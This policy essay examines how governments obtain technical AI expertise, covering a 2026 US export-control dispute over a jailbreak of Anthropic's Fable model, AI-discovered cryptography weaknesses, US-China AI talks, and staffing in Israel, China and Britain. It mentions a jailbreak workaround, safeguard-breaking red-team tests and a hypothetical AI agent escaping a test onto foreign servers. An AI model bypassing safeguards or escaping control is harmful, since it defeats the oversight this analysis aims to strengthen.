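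The government's defense comes mostly from unnamed officials in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. They said Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave Fable's users the full hacking abilities of Mythos. If officials believed that, they had good reason to hurry, because anyone in the world could have had a tool that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous to release. Unlike an attack on a bank, export controls could be reversed later. The officials also said that Anthropic had dismissed their concerns, even though it knew this release would be the first test of the June 2 order.

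Anthropic's side disputes most of this. A source close to the company told Fox Business that the first call contained no technical details, only a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. But Anthropic does seem to have resisted taking the model down. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, turned down requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. His refusal would have left officials with fewer mild options.

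The underlying question in the dispute was whether Amazon's method let people do anything they couldn't already do with other models, which a test could answer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that it did not. Several weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could also write the one piece of attack code, even Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a great deal of money at stake, but it named the models, so Amazon or the government could repeat the comparison and expose any cheating.

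CAISI could have run Amazon's prompts on older models before Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order, but there's no public sign that anyone asked it to. By the following week, its director was holding technical meetings in Washington. Officials who feared serious harm on June 12 could have asked Anthropic to suspend Fable for a day while CAISI compared the models. If the company had refused, a temporary order would have been much easier to justify.

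Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The company says it stops the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. CAISI researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic reported that fairly, CAISI's conclusion is awkward for the government, because it covers the safeguards in place when Lutnick acted. CAISI doesn't seem to have published its own account, and officials had told it that month to stop publishing evaluations.

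The government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again from June 26, and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30. In a post quoted by Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Anthropic had changed the safeguards before the controls were lifted, so their removal doesn't prove that the order was a mistake. The comparison with weaker models is better evidence that the danger was always small.

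Besides reducing sales, the order cut off foreign partners' access, including that of Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the few bodies that could have given Washington a second opinion on the model. It may also have made companies less willing to talk to the government. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that developers might keep more models to themselves and discuss fewer vulnerabilities with officials. So far, Anthropic has instead promised officials earlier access to important models, engineers to work beside government testers, and quick notice of serious weaknesses. But it made these promises just after its two best models had been shut down, and a company with less to fear might not offer as much.

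Anthropic also began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for rating the severity of a jailbreak. It has four criteria: how much the technique adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. An official with no background in AI could have asked Amazon these questions over the phone. If Anthropic's tests are right, the answer to the first would probably have been "very little". The government should still have its own people check the scale, because the companies are writing it for their own products.

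### The cryptography findings

Encryption depends on mathematical problems that are very hard to solve without a secret key. In 2026, researchers testing unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI separately discovered weaknesses in some of the mathematics behind encryption now in use. They told the US government, restricted access to the findings and consulted officials about what to reveal and when. They confirmed this publicly on December 5 without naming the affected algorithms.

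The NSA was the right agency to tell because it has its own codebreakers, but it has never explained how it checked the discoveries. The best evidence that experts checked them comes from Britain. Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, and that his agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He didn't say whether his own staff had repeated the work.

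The NSA's response was also more specific than the June order. On December 2 it told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption, which uses different mathematics to withstand quantum computers. Its accompanying guidance listed the encryption methods operators should find and remove, and suggested that longer versions of some established methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA, could serve as a stopgap. The agency left the new post-quantum standards unchanged. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that it also joined CISA and the White House cyber office in stating that the discoveries were not "an immediate and widespread threat". Whitehouse saw no immediate threat either, and Britain kept its 2030 deadline for the most important systems.

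Some results in cryptography are unusually easy to verify. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, uses Anthropic's July findings to explain why some are easier to verify than others. The attack on HAWK ran in a few hours against a weakened version of the scheme, so anyone could run the code and see whether it recovered the secret keys. The attack on simplified AES only made an existing attack faster. A computer can check a proof of such a claim, but a human expert usually has to confirm that it proves the intended claim. It isn't public whether the December findings are more like the HAWK result or the AES one. Either way, the NSA could check a mathematical argument without trusting the company or learning how its model worked.

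The public warning still caused confusion. On November 30, two days before the NSA's notice, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind some of the post-quantum standards. Outside cryptographers considered it impractical. Many people assumed that the NSA meant this research, even though the agency was urging everyone to adopt those standards. Whitehouse corrected the misunderstanding on December 3, and the companies did the same two days later. The American agencies could have clarified this in one sentence on December 2 without revealing anything about the secret discoveries.

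Experts guessed at the missing details, and Tsai (2026) collected several of their guesses in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves, a popular family of cryptographic methods, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, while RSA might be fine for now. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, had been briefed and couldn't give details, but he advised people to assume that both were affected. The Financial Times' sources said the research hadn't broken RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026). Bitcoin fell sharply. By Saturday a US official was assuring reporters that bank accounts were safe and nobody needed to hoard food, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi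 and Kay, 2026).

Keeping the weak algorithms secret caused some confusion, but naming them would have shown attackers where to look. The companies say they reported the weaknesses promptly, but they won't publish the exact dates they found them, so outsiders can't tell whether the government waited days or months to hear about them.

### How far the contrast goes

In December, people who could work through the mathematics saw the companies' claims first, and the government responded with specific advice. When a claim about a safeguard went first to a cabinet secretary in June, the government cut off every foreign user. The difference is evidence for sending technical claims to technical staff before anyone decides how to respond. It is weaker evidence for hiring more experts, since CAISI already had people who could have examined Amazon's report.

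But the two cases differed in other ways that could explain the result. Officials seem to have had weeks or months to consider the encryption weaknesses, but had hours to consider Fable, which was already in public use. Anthropic and OpenAI volunteered their discoveries, whereas Amazon reported a problem with another company's product. The administration also distrusted Anthropic in June, after months of fighting over military uses of Claude, but relations had improved by December. Officials might have overruled an expert in the room on June 12.

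The claim about classified systems also came from the head of the NSA, the same agency that handled the encryption findings. Its staff presumably knew what Mythos had and hadn't done, but Rudd's remark was passed on without those details. Experts help an agency understand a test, but senators and ministers who hear about it later can still misunderstand it. They would need a short written summary with the number of tries, the starting conditions and a comparison, or an adviser who knows to ask for such a summary.

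All three cases became public because they were dramatic. Companies must have given the government many ordinary briefings in 2026, and outsiders don't know how often officials drew the wrong conclusions from them. It isn't certain that the NSA judged the encryption findings correctly, because the findings are still secret.

Agencies could collect better evidence cheaply. After each company briefing, officials could write down what they believe the model can do and how sure they are, and six months later compare their notes with test results. If an agency sent an engineer to a random half of those briefings, it would learn within a year or two how much the engineer's questions improved its estimates.

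## Technology expertise in foreign ministries

Diplomats have to judge technical claims they can't check themselves, many of them from a rival government. They then write commitments that engineers on both sides may try to get around.

The effect of an export control can depend on one number. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of chips that combined high computing power with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia designed a version for China, the A800, with connections slow enough to escape the rule, and a year later the Commerce Department had to rewrite the rule. American diplomats don't set these limits, but they have to persuade countries such as Japan and the Netherlands to adopt similar ones, and engineers there will ask why the limits are set where they are. A delegate to a standards body who misses the significance of a definition could accept a test that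 favors another country's companies.

Diplomats also make promises about what AI can do. DiNanno (2026), the under secretary responsible for arms control, told senators in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department* that arms control agreements must be verifiable and enforceable. He also wants, "in the very near term", an AI system to verify compliance with the ban on biological weapons. Before he offers such a system to other governments, someone has to tell him how often it would mistake a vaccine plant for a weapons program.

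### Checking a limit on training compute

Suppose two governments consider banning any training run that uses more than 10^27 arithmetic operations. One country has a data center with 200,000 chips, each capable of 2 × 10^15 operations per second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they average 40% of that speed during training. The data center then performs 1.6 × 10^20 operations per second, or about 1.4 × 10^25 a day, and reaches the limit in 72 days.

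If training runs at 30% of the top speed, reaching the limit takes 96 days, and at 50% it takes 58. An inspector who knows the exact number of chips and the dates of the run could therefore still be unsure whether the developer broke the rule. From outside, a data center training a model also looks much like one answering customers' questions.

To judge whether anyone could check the limit, a negotiator would need to know:

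- how many suitable chips the other country has, including any that its companies rent abroad or smuggle in;
- whether the chips' own records can distinguish training from ordinary use, and how easily the host could fake them;
- what counts as one run, since a developer could stop at 9 × 10^26 operations and later train the same model for as many again under a new name;
- which operations count, since many chips work about twice as fast with less precise numbers, and developers also use older models to write training material for new ones;
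- how quickly training methods are improving. If the computing power needed for a given ability halves every year, after three years the limit would allow a model that would have needed eight times as much at the start.

A good treaty lawyer might spot the loophole about renaming the model without help. Most of the other questions need someone who has run a large training job or knows whom to ask. They might estimate that a cheater could reach three times the limit before anyone noticed. Whether to accept that risk is a political decision, but a minister needs the estimate to make it sensibly.

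### Careers built around countries

American diplomats usually spend two or three years in a post before moving to another country or subject. Rotation gives future ambassadors broad experience and keeps officers from growing too close to one host government. The Foreign Service has long sorted its officers into five career tracks (consular, economic, management, political and public diplomacy), none of which is for technology.

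The State Department will invest heavily in a skill that officers can use again. Its full Mandarin course takes about 88 weeks, which is worthwhile because an officer may serve in several Mandarin-speaking posts. An officer who spends two years on AI policy has no similar series of posts ahead and may go on to run a visa section. Knowledge of AI also goes out of date much faster than knowledge of Mandarin, and it does so as quickly for diplomats as for military officers.

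### The State Department's technology bureaus

The State Department created the Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy in April 2022 to build more lasting expertise. GAO's testimony *Cyber Diplomacy* (Love-Grayer, 2025) puts the bureau's budget at about $24 million in each of fiscal years 2023 and 2024, with 108 positions. The Arms Control Association reported an earlier plan for 80 staff and $20.8 million.

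Most of the bureau's work concerned cybersecurity, telecommunications and internet freedom. In January 2023 the department set up a separate special envoy's office to lead its strategy on AI, quantum computing and biotechnology. The envoy reported directly to the secretary of state. The department promised "a center of expertise and energy" in its press release, quoted in OODA Loop's *The State Department Launches the Office of the Special Envoy*. Officials at the cyber bureau told GAO that the two offices overlapped on some AI issues.

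The bureau had trained more than 250 cyber and digital officers by March 2025. Its goal had been to have one in every embassy by the end of 2024. The number trained would be about enough if they all stayed in those jobs, but the rotation system makes that unlikely. The department also made knowledge of cyber issues a criterion for choosing ambassadors. Officials credited the bureau with raising technical literacy across the department, but they were assessing their own work. GAO thought it was too early to tell whether the bureau was making measurable progress. The bureau's head expected trouble competing with companies for skilled staff.

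The testimony's best example of technical staff working on an agreement comes from another part of the department, the bureau that deals with international crime. The bureau led a team of specialists in cybercrime policy, technology and law enforcement, some from other agencies, in negotiations on the 2024 UN cybercrime treaty. GAO doesn't identify any clause that the team changed, so even this example is only modest evidence that technical staff affected the agreement.

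In April 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a reorganization that would cut the department's US-based staff by 15% (Kimball, 2025, *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices*). The plan moved the cyber bureau, whose head had reported to the deputy secretary, under the official in charge of economic growth. Cybersecurity Dive called this a demotion and reported that it had alarmed experts and former officials. The bureau also lost its international cybersecurity division to a new Bureau of Emerging Threats, according to OODA Loop's *What Does Restructuring State's Cyber Program Mean for the U.S. Cyber Plan*. The special envoy's position ended with the change of administration.

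The Bureau of Emerging Threats has five offices and reports to DiNanno (Computer Weekly). It covers threats in cyberspace, in space and under the sea, as well as the misuse of AI and quantum computing. DiNanno argues that the department failed to anticipate how adversaries could use new technology as a weapon. Putting AI threats near arms control makes some sense, since both involve verification. But an agreement on how to test frontier models would affect both trade and security, which the department now divides between two under secretaries.

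Anny Vu, the career diplomat who runs the bureau, previously led the US embassy in Beijing as chargé d'affaires, according to JNS's *US State Department launches Bureau of Emerging Threats*. She should be very useful in talks with China if she has engineers to consult. The department doesn't seem to have published how many bureau staff work on AI, or how many of them have a technical background.

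### Technology ambassadors

In 2017, Denmark sent Casper Klynge, a career diplomat, to Silicon Valley as its first technology ambassador. The Danish government reasoned that it should have an envoy to the largest technology companies because they affect Danes as much as many countries do. Klynge had a small team with staff in California, Copenhagen and Beijing. France, Switzerland and others have since appointed envoys for digital affairs, and the European Union opened an office in San Francisco in 2022.

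An ambassador like this can get a meeting with a company and hear about a product early. For a small country that can't test frontier models itself, this may be the best source of information available. But the ambassador depends on the company's account, as did the officials who attended briefings on Mythos. Companies also want to hire people with these contacts, and Klynge left for Microsoft in 2020.

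Denmark worked with the State Department on the Copenhagen Pledge on Tech for Democracy, which attracted governments, companies and civil society groups from more than 100 countries. The pledge concerns digital freedom, and signing it requires little technical knowledge, so its broad support doesn't show that a technology ambassador could help negotiate a limit on training compute.

### Scientists on loan

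A ministry can also borrow scientists for a negotiation, as arms control delegations did. In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet scientists met in Geneva to work out how to detect nuclear tests. They agreed that a network of about 170 land stations and some ships could detect them. That autumn, new American underground tests showed that explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the scientists had thought. The Soviet Union refused to reopen the technical findings, and the test ban treaty of 1963 left out underground tests.

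A later group did better by staying together. From 1976, government seismologists and other specialists met regularly in Geneva and ran three worldwide trials of sharing earthquake data. Their work became the basis for the network that monitors the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty. The treaty has never entered into force, but the network has detected North Korea's nuclear tests. This is much stronger evidence of effect than there is for the specialist bureaus or technology ambassadors. However, the work took 20 years, and frontier models change every few months.

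Borrowed scientists were useful to American arms control delegations partly because permanent staff could give them the right questions. From 1961 to 1999 the United States had a separate Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, whose permanent staff prepared positions between rounds of talks and remembered what the other side had said. Supporters of borrowing could still reasonably argue that a foreign ministry has too little work for a full-time frontier researcher, who would soon fall behind the field.

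### Who sat at the table with China

The United States and China held their first official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy, led the American team. The foreign ministry's North American and Oceanian department led the Chinese team, with help from four agencies responsible for science, planning, the internet and industry, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The meeting produced no joint statement or project.

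MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, say the discussion drifted into politics and trade because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* instead describes a channel run by generalists. "Technical" may mean different things in the two accounts, since an expert in technology policy may never have tested a model. Chhabra and Center worked on technology policy, and neither account names a model tester on either side.

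Asia Society also thinks the channel ended when the administration changed mainly because of the lack of technical institutions. That seems doubtful, since a new president replaces the White House officials who run such talks and would probably have done so whatever their technical expertise. But the argument has some basis, because CAISI, which does employ testers, survived the same transition under a new name.

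In May 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks on AI, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took charge of the American side. The Treasury hasn't traditionally had a major role in AI policy, and Asia Society expected the work to strain his small staff. According to Quartz (2026), China wanted technical rather than political talks, but in July it was still deciding which ministries to send. In September, 29 House Democrats asked Bessent and Rubio to help AI researchers from the two countries discuss safety (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026)).

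The governments discussed AI two days later, on September 20, at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan. Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). All four were economic or trade officials. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry later called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. Working-level teams continued the talks into Monday and may have included people who understand frontier models, but public accounts seem to name only the leaders.

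Bessent proposed that the United States and China warn each other about AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. The presidents' summit that week ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). But the White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Before the next summit, in Shenzhen, Bessent said the two countries would use the dialogue to share testing methods and create a direct channel for alerts, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

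Sharing test methods takes technical judgment, because a detailed hacking test could reveal which weaknesses American agencies know about, while a vague description would teach the other side nothing. MacCarthy and Schonander want senior officials to bring experts from the relevant agencies to these exchanges. CAISI is the obvious source, but Asia Society warns that its published assessments of Chinese models would make it an awkward diplomatic partner. Asia Society adds that American officials, including CAISI's, have not engaged seriously with Chinese safety researchers at international meetings. Borrowed experts would therefore lack the personal trust that the seismologists had years to build.

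After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That could mean that an officer studies each target or has ten seconds to approve a list of 50, and someone who knows how targeting software works would have asked which the leaders meant.

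The alert channel is the hardest part to staff with borrowed people. If a message arrives at 3 a.m. saying that a Chinese company's AI agent has escaped from a test and may be running on American servers, whoever answers must quickly ask which model it is, what passwords it has, and how to recognize its traffic. Days before the planned November talks, public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The two governments could test their arrangements with little effort by sending each other an unannounced practice alert and timing how long someone who understands it takes to call back.

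## How Israel, China and the United Kingdom staff technical expertise

Other governments are short of the same experts but get them in different ways. Israel drafts its most talented teenagers and trains them itself. China draws on companies and universities that would find it hard to refuse the army. Britain hires researchers from frontier developers, often for a fixed term. The three countries differ in too many other ways for a controlled comparison, but each has used its method long enough for some weaknesses to show.

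### Israel: selection at 18

Most Jewish Israelis must serve in the military from the age of 18, men for about two and a half to three years and women for about two. The army exempts most Arab citizens, and for decades it exempted most ultra-Orthodox men. It can test nearly everyone else before a university or company can recruit them.

Israeli candidates take reasoning tests and interviews while still at school. The intelligence corps invites the most promising to further tests for Unit 8200, which intercepts communications and carries out cyber operations, like the NSA. Few 17-year-olds have a work record, so the unit looks for people who learn quickly. It teaches them programming, Arabic or another specialty for up to about six months, then assigns them to real operations. In return for the longer courses, recruits usually agree to serve extra years. An after-school program called Magshimim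 teaches programming to teenagers in outlying towns, who might otherwise do badly in selection.

Talpiot is much smaller and requires far more time. Two professors at the Hebrew University proposed it after Egypt and Syria surprised Israel in the 1973 war, and the first class started in 1979. It takes about 50 recruits a year from thousands of candidates. Recruits spend around three years on a degree in physics, mathematics or computer science, and visit units across the armed forces to learn what each one needs. They must then serve at least six years, mostly in military research and development. That is far longer than the single technical posting an American officer may get after a master's degree in AI.

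Pay affects who stays in the Israeli army but not who joins, since conscripts receive only a small allowance. Veterans of Unit 8200 founded or helped to found Check Point and Palo Alto Networks, two of the largest cybersecurity companies, and a Talpiot graduate, Assaf Rappaport, runs Wiz, which Google agreed to buy for $32 billion in 2025. The army gets some of these people back through reserve duty, without having to recruit them or clear them again.

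Reserve duty has mattered most for language models, because neither 18-year-old conscripts nor the officers who teach them have trained a frontier model. In March 2025 the Guardian and its Israeli partners reported that Unit 8200 was building a ChatGPT-like system from intercepted Arabic conversations, and that the work sped up after October 2023, when the army called up reservists who had built such models in industry. Conscription gave Israel plenty of engineers, but reservists brought the research-level understanding from their jobs at companies.

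Israel also depends on foreign suppliers. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some of the cloud and AI services Unit 8200 used, after the Guardian reported that the unit had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Although the unit's engineers could move the data elsewhere, they had no way to make Microsoft restore the services.

### What 8200 knew before October 7

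On October 7, 2023, Hamas killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and took roughly 250 hostages. The New York Times later reported that Israeli intelligence had obtained Hamas's roughly 40-page plan more than a year before the attack. In July 2023, a veteran analyst in Unit 8200 warned that a Hamas training exercise closely matched the plan. A colonel responsible for Gaza praised her work but dismissed the scenario as imaginary. Senior officers had believed for years that Hamas wanted to avoid a large war, and the army's inquiry found in 2025 that this belief had shaped how they interpreted other information.

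Critics blame a unit that had come to value engineering over languages and knowledge of the region. Its commander at the time, Yossi Sariel, who had written a book about combining human and artificial intelligence, resigned in 2024. The criticism has some merit. About a year before the attack, the unit had stopped listening to Hamas fighters' hand-held radios because it thought the effort was wasted, which was a misjudgment of Hamas rather than a technical error. The intelligence directorate has since expanded its teaching of Arabic and Islam.

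But the analyst who got it right also worked in Unit 8200. She had the document, the intercepts and the experience to put them together, but she had no way to make a colonel test his assumption. More Arabic lessons would not have helped her. Israel had set up a devil's advocate office in military intelligence after the 1973 failure, and it didn't prevent this one. CAISI's testers had a milder version of the same problem during the June dispute over Fable. An agency can hire excellent technical people and still reach the wrong answer if nobody has to respond to what they find.

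### China: military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of making civilian industry, universities and infrastructure also serve the armed forces, and using military technology to help the economy. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in the mid-2010s and from 2017 chaired the commission in charge of it. Under this policy, engineers can work on military problems without joining the military.

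China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) gets AI expertise mainly through contracts. CSET, a Georgetown research center, examined more than 2,800 AI-related contract notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. State-owned defense companies and research institutes were the biggest winners, but nearly three-quarters of the organizations that won at least two contracts were newer suppliers with no declared state ownership. The PLA evidently buys much of its AI from the private sector, as the Pentagon does. Chinese companies have less freedom than American ones to attach conditions, and seem very unlikely to sue the defense ministry as Anthropic sued the Pentagon, because the Communist Party has influence inside most large firms and the law requires them to assist national intelligence work.

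Universities supply graduates to the state's own defense industry. An earlier CSET study found that about three-quarters of the graduates the big state defense companies hired from the universities it examined came from seven institutions, known as the Seven Sons of National Defense. The PLA also has its own National University of Defense Technology in Changsha, whose cadets become officers. The PLA used to sponsor students at civilian universities, as American officer training programs do, but it stopped taking high school graduates into that scheme in 2017 and now recruits more people who already have degrees.

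Some of those graduates take civilian posts inside the army. The PLA rewrote the rules for these jobs in 2017 and has since filled them through national recruitment drives with a written exam. Civilian staff teach, translate, do research and maintain equipment. They do not have to rotate through commands, so they can keep working in their specialty, which addresses the problem American officers described to CSET. Candidates must pass a political check that extends to their families, which probably excludes some people with foreign ties, as American clearances do.

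In April 2024 China replaced its Strategic Support Force, which had combined space, cyber and electronic warfare since the end of 2015, with separate forces for space, cyberspace and information support. All three report directly to the Central Military Commission, through which Xi Jinping controls the military. The Information Support Force runs the networks that carry data among the services. In 2025 it got its own engineering university in Wuhan, which should help it train network engineers. But the specialists went through two large reorganizations in under nine years, so Chinese AI staff may not have had more stability than the Pentagon's.

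### What Chinese officers complain about

China's military newspapers have criticized the force's own people for years. One common slogan, the "five incapables", refers to commanders who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. Writers on AI often call for "compound talent", people who understand both combat and algorithms, and complain that there are too few. American officers told CSET much the same. China's greater power over companies and universities doesn't seem to have produced people who know both fields, perhaps because learning the military half requires years of service.

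*China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a 2024 CSET study by Sam Bresnick, reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles and also found concerns about poor data, weak networks and AI systems that commanders could not trust. Better recruiting would help with only some of these problems.

The Chinese Communist Party controls the newspapers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), so a published complaint about a shortage of AI specialists usually has official approval and may be meant to prod officers or justify a new program. Such complaints are decent evidence of what leaders worry about, but they can't show how large the shortage is. Journal articles may come from academy teachers who work far from any operational unit. Contract notices are better evidence because the PLA needs suppliers to read them, but they omit secret purchases, and China has made some of its databases harder to reach from abroad.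 There seem to be no reliable public figures on what the PLA pays its AI staff or how long they stay.

One published case gives a fairly clear picture of the Chinese military's access to models. In 2024 Chinese researchers, some from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, described ChatBIT, a military question-answering tool they had built on Meta's open-weight model Llama, and Reuters reported it that November. Strong Chinese open-weight models have appeared since, and the PLA can copy them onto a closed network without asking their developers. How well the PLA tests these models is unknown.

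### How Britain's AI Security Institute recruits

The United Kingdom set up its AI Security Institute in November 2023 inside a civilian ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It had more than 100 technical staff by the summer of 2026 and had tested over 30 advanced models, according to DSIT (2026). The institute says its budget is £66 million a year, or about $88 million, nearly nine times CAISI's regular budget. It also has priority access to public supercomputers.

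Several of its leaders came from the companies it tests. Between them, Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, led OpenAI's governance team. The chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining, when the company was worth a small fraction of its 2026 value. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article, quotes him calling the choice "expensive".

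Below its senior leaders, the AI Security Institute pays staff up to £145,000 (about $195,000), slightly less than the $197,200 cap on most American civil servants' pay. An undated job advertisement, *Cyber Security Researcher, AISI*, lists salaries of £85,000 to £135,000. The institute reaches these salaries by adding a "technical talent allowance" to base pay. At the lowest grade, the allowance at least doubles a base salary of £42,495. The employer also adds a pension contribution of 28.97%. Many staff still gave up pay packages worth millions to do what some of them call a "tour of duty". If Britain can recruit such people at these salaries, the American pay cap can't be the whole reason that CAISI is small.

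Hiring rules probably made more difference. AI companies normally take about a week from application to first day, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). British law requires fair and open competition for civil service jobs but lets the commission, which regulates hiring, grant exceptions. When the institute asked for help in 2024, the commission tried out "class approvals". It approved in advance a type of job and a way of assessing candidates, which included several technical and behavioral interviews. The institute could then appoint a small number of people without asking each time. The commission monitored the results, raised the limit as the institute's reporting improved, and publishes the more senior appointments. Other organizations can now use the method. The commission is describing its own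 success and gives no figures for how long hiring took, but the method could plausibly save weeks.

The institute hired quickly, but the jobs were less permanent. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) shows that the head of testing, for example, got a temporary appointment of 24 months. Short terms fit the argument that knowledge of frontier models goes out of date anyway. There seem to be no public figures on how many people leave when their terms end, so it's too early to say whether the institute can keep replacing them.

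The advertised job requires only the baseline check for people who work with government assets. It is open to Irish citizens, Commonwealth citizens with the right to work in Britain, and many Europeans already settled there. The leader of the institute's red team, Xander Davies, is a 25-year-old American who chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. An American agency that needs everyone to hold a Top Secret clearance could not hire a foreigner for the equivalent job. The institute works with the intelligence agencies when a question involves secrets.

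The AI Security Institute has produced good results so far. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Davies's team broke through the safeguards on a new version of ChatGPT in about six hours. The Star reports that the institute found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested. It also reports that developers don't tell the researchers how they train the models, while the institute claims "privileged access to their development approaches". Both could be true if companies describe their methods in conversation but don't hand over details.

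The institute has also kept its funding and the attention of Downing Street under three prime ministers. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute warned in November of "significant limitations" in current safety methods, and that Prime Minister Andy Burnham gave a parliamentary committee his own warning about AI.

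### GCHQ, Dstl and the Ministry of Defence

The rest of the British state has not hired this way. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, does not publish how many AI specialists it employs. Most of its jobs need Developed Vetting, roughly the British equivalent of a Top Secret clearance, which can take many months and requires close ties to Britain. GCHQ's former chief AI officer, Adam Beaumont, was the institute's interim director. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), part of the Ministry of Defence, has several thousand scientists and engineers and does some AI research itself, but it passes much of its work to companies and universities. In 2024 the government brought GCHQ, Dstl, the institute and two universities together in a Laboratory for AI Security Research, with about £8 million in initial funding.

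The Ministry of Defence has had the most trouble. In January 2025 a UK Parliament committee found a "say-do gap" between ministers' speeches about AI and what the ministry did. Few projects had got past small experiments, and the ministry treated AI as "a novelty or a niche interest". In its 2022 strategy, the ministry had promised a framework for AI skills, a head of the AI profession, new career paths and more use of specialist reservists, and had told each of its parts to respond within six months. Two and a half years later it was unclear which parts had done so, and only the Army had published its own full strategy. Some of the committee's witnesses sell AI to the military and would gain if it bought more, but the missing plans are documented.

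The committee also reported a shortage of AI professionals. The ministry struggles to compete on pay, and many people who study AI or work on it in British companies are not British citizens, according to The Stack's *MPs tell UK military to adopt fail fast mindset*. In 2025 the armed forces opened a fast route for cyber recruits with a starting salary of just over £40,000. That is high by military standards but half the lowest salary in the institute's range.

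This contrast is more informative than most comparisons between countries, because the institute and the ministry recruit from the same labor market under the same government. The institute got an exception to the hiring rules, large pay supplements and permission to hire many foreigners, and it could offer candidates the newest models to work on. Nobody has separated the effects of these advantages. The ministry also needs far more people than the institute's hundred or so, and could hardly make exceptions for them all. DSIT, the institute's parent department, still lists a failure to build enough digital skills among its principal risks.

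### The American request of September 2026

The institute has no legal right to see any model. In early September, Anthropic left it out of pre-release testing of a model for the first time, Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. Politico cited a senior administration official and another person familiar with the matter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day.

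The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners saw the models, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. It is reasonable to want to fix one's own networks first, since a model that finds flaws quickly endangers anyone who hasn't patched them. But the institute had tested Mythos within days of its announcement in April, so either the policy was newer than the official suggested or American agencies had finished very early that time.

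The administration had dropped the request by October 11, according to a Telegraph story that Reuters relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count 17 days without access, the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories. The wait for Mythos 5.1 probably lasted at least a month. The interruption was the second in four months, after the June export controls.

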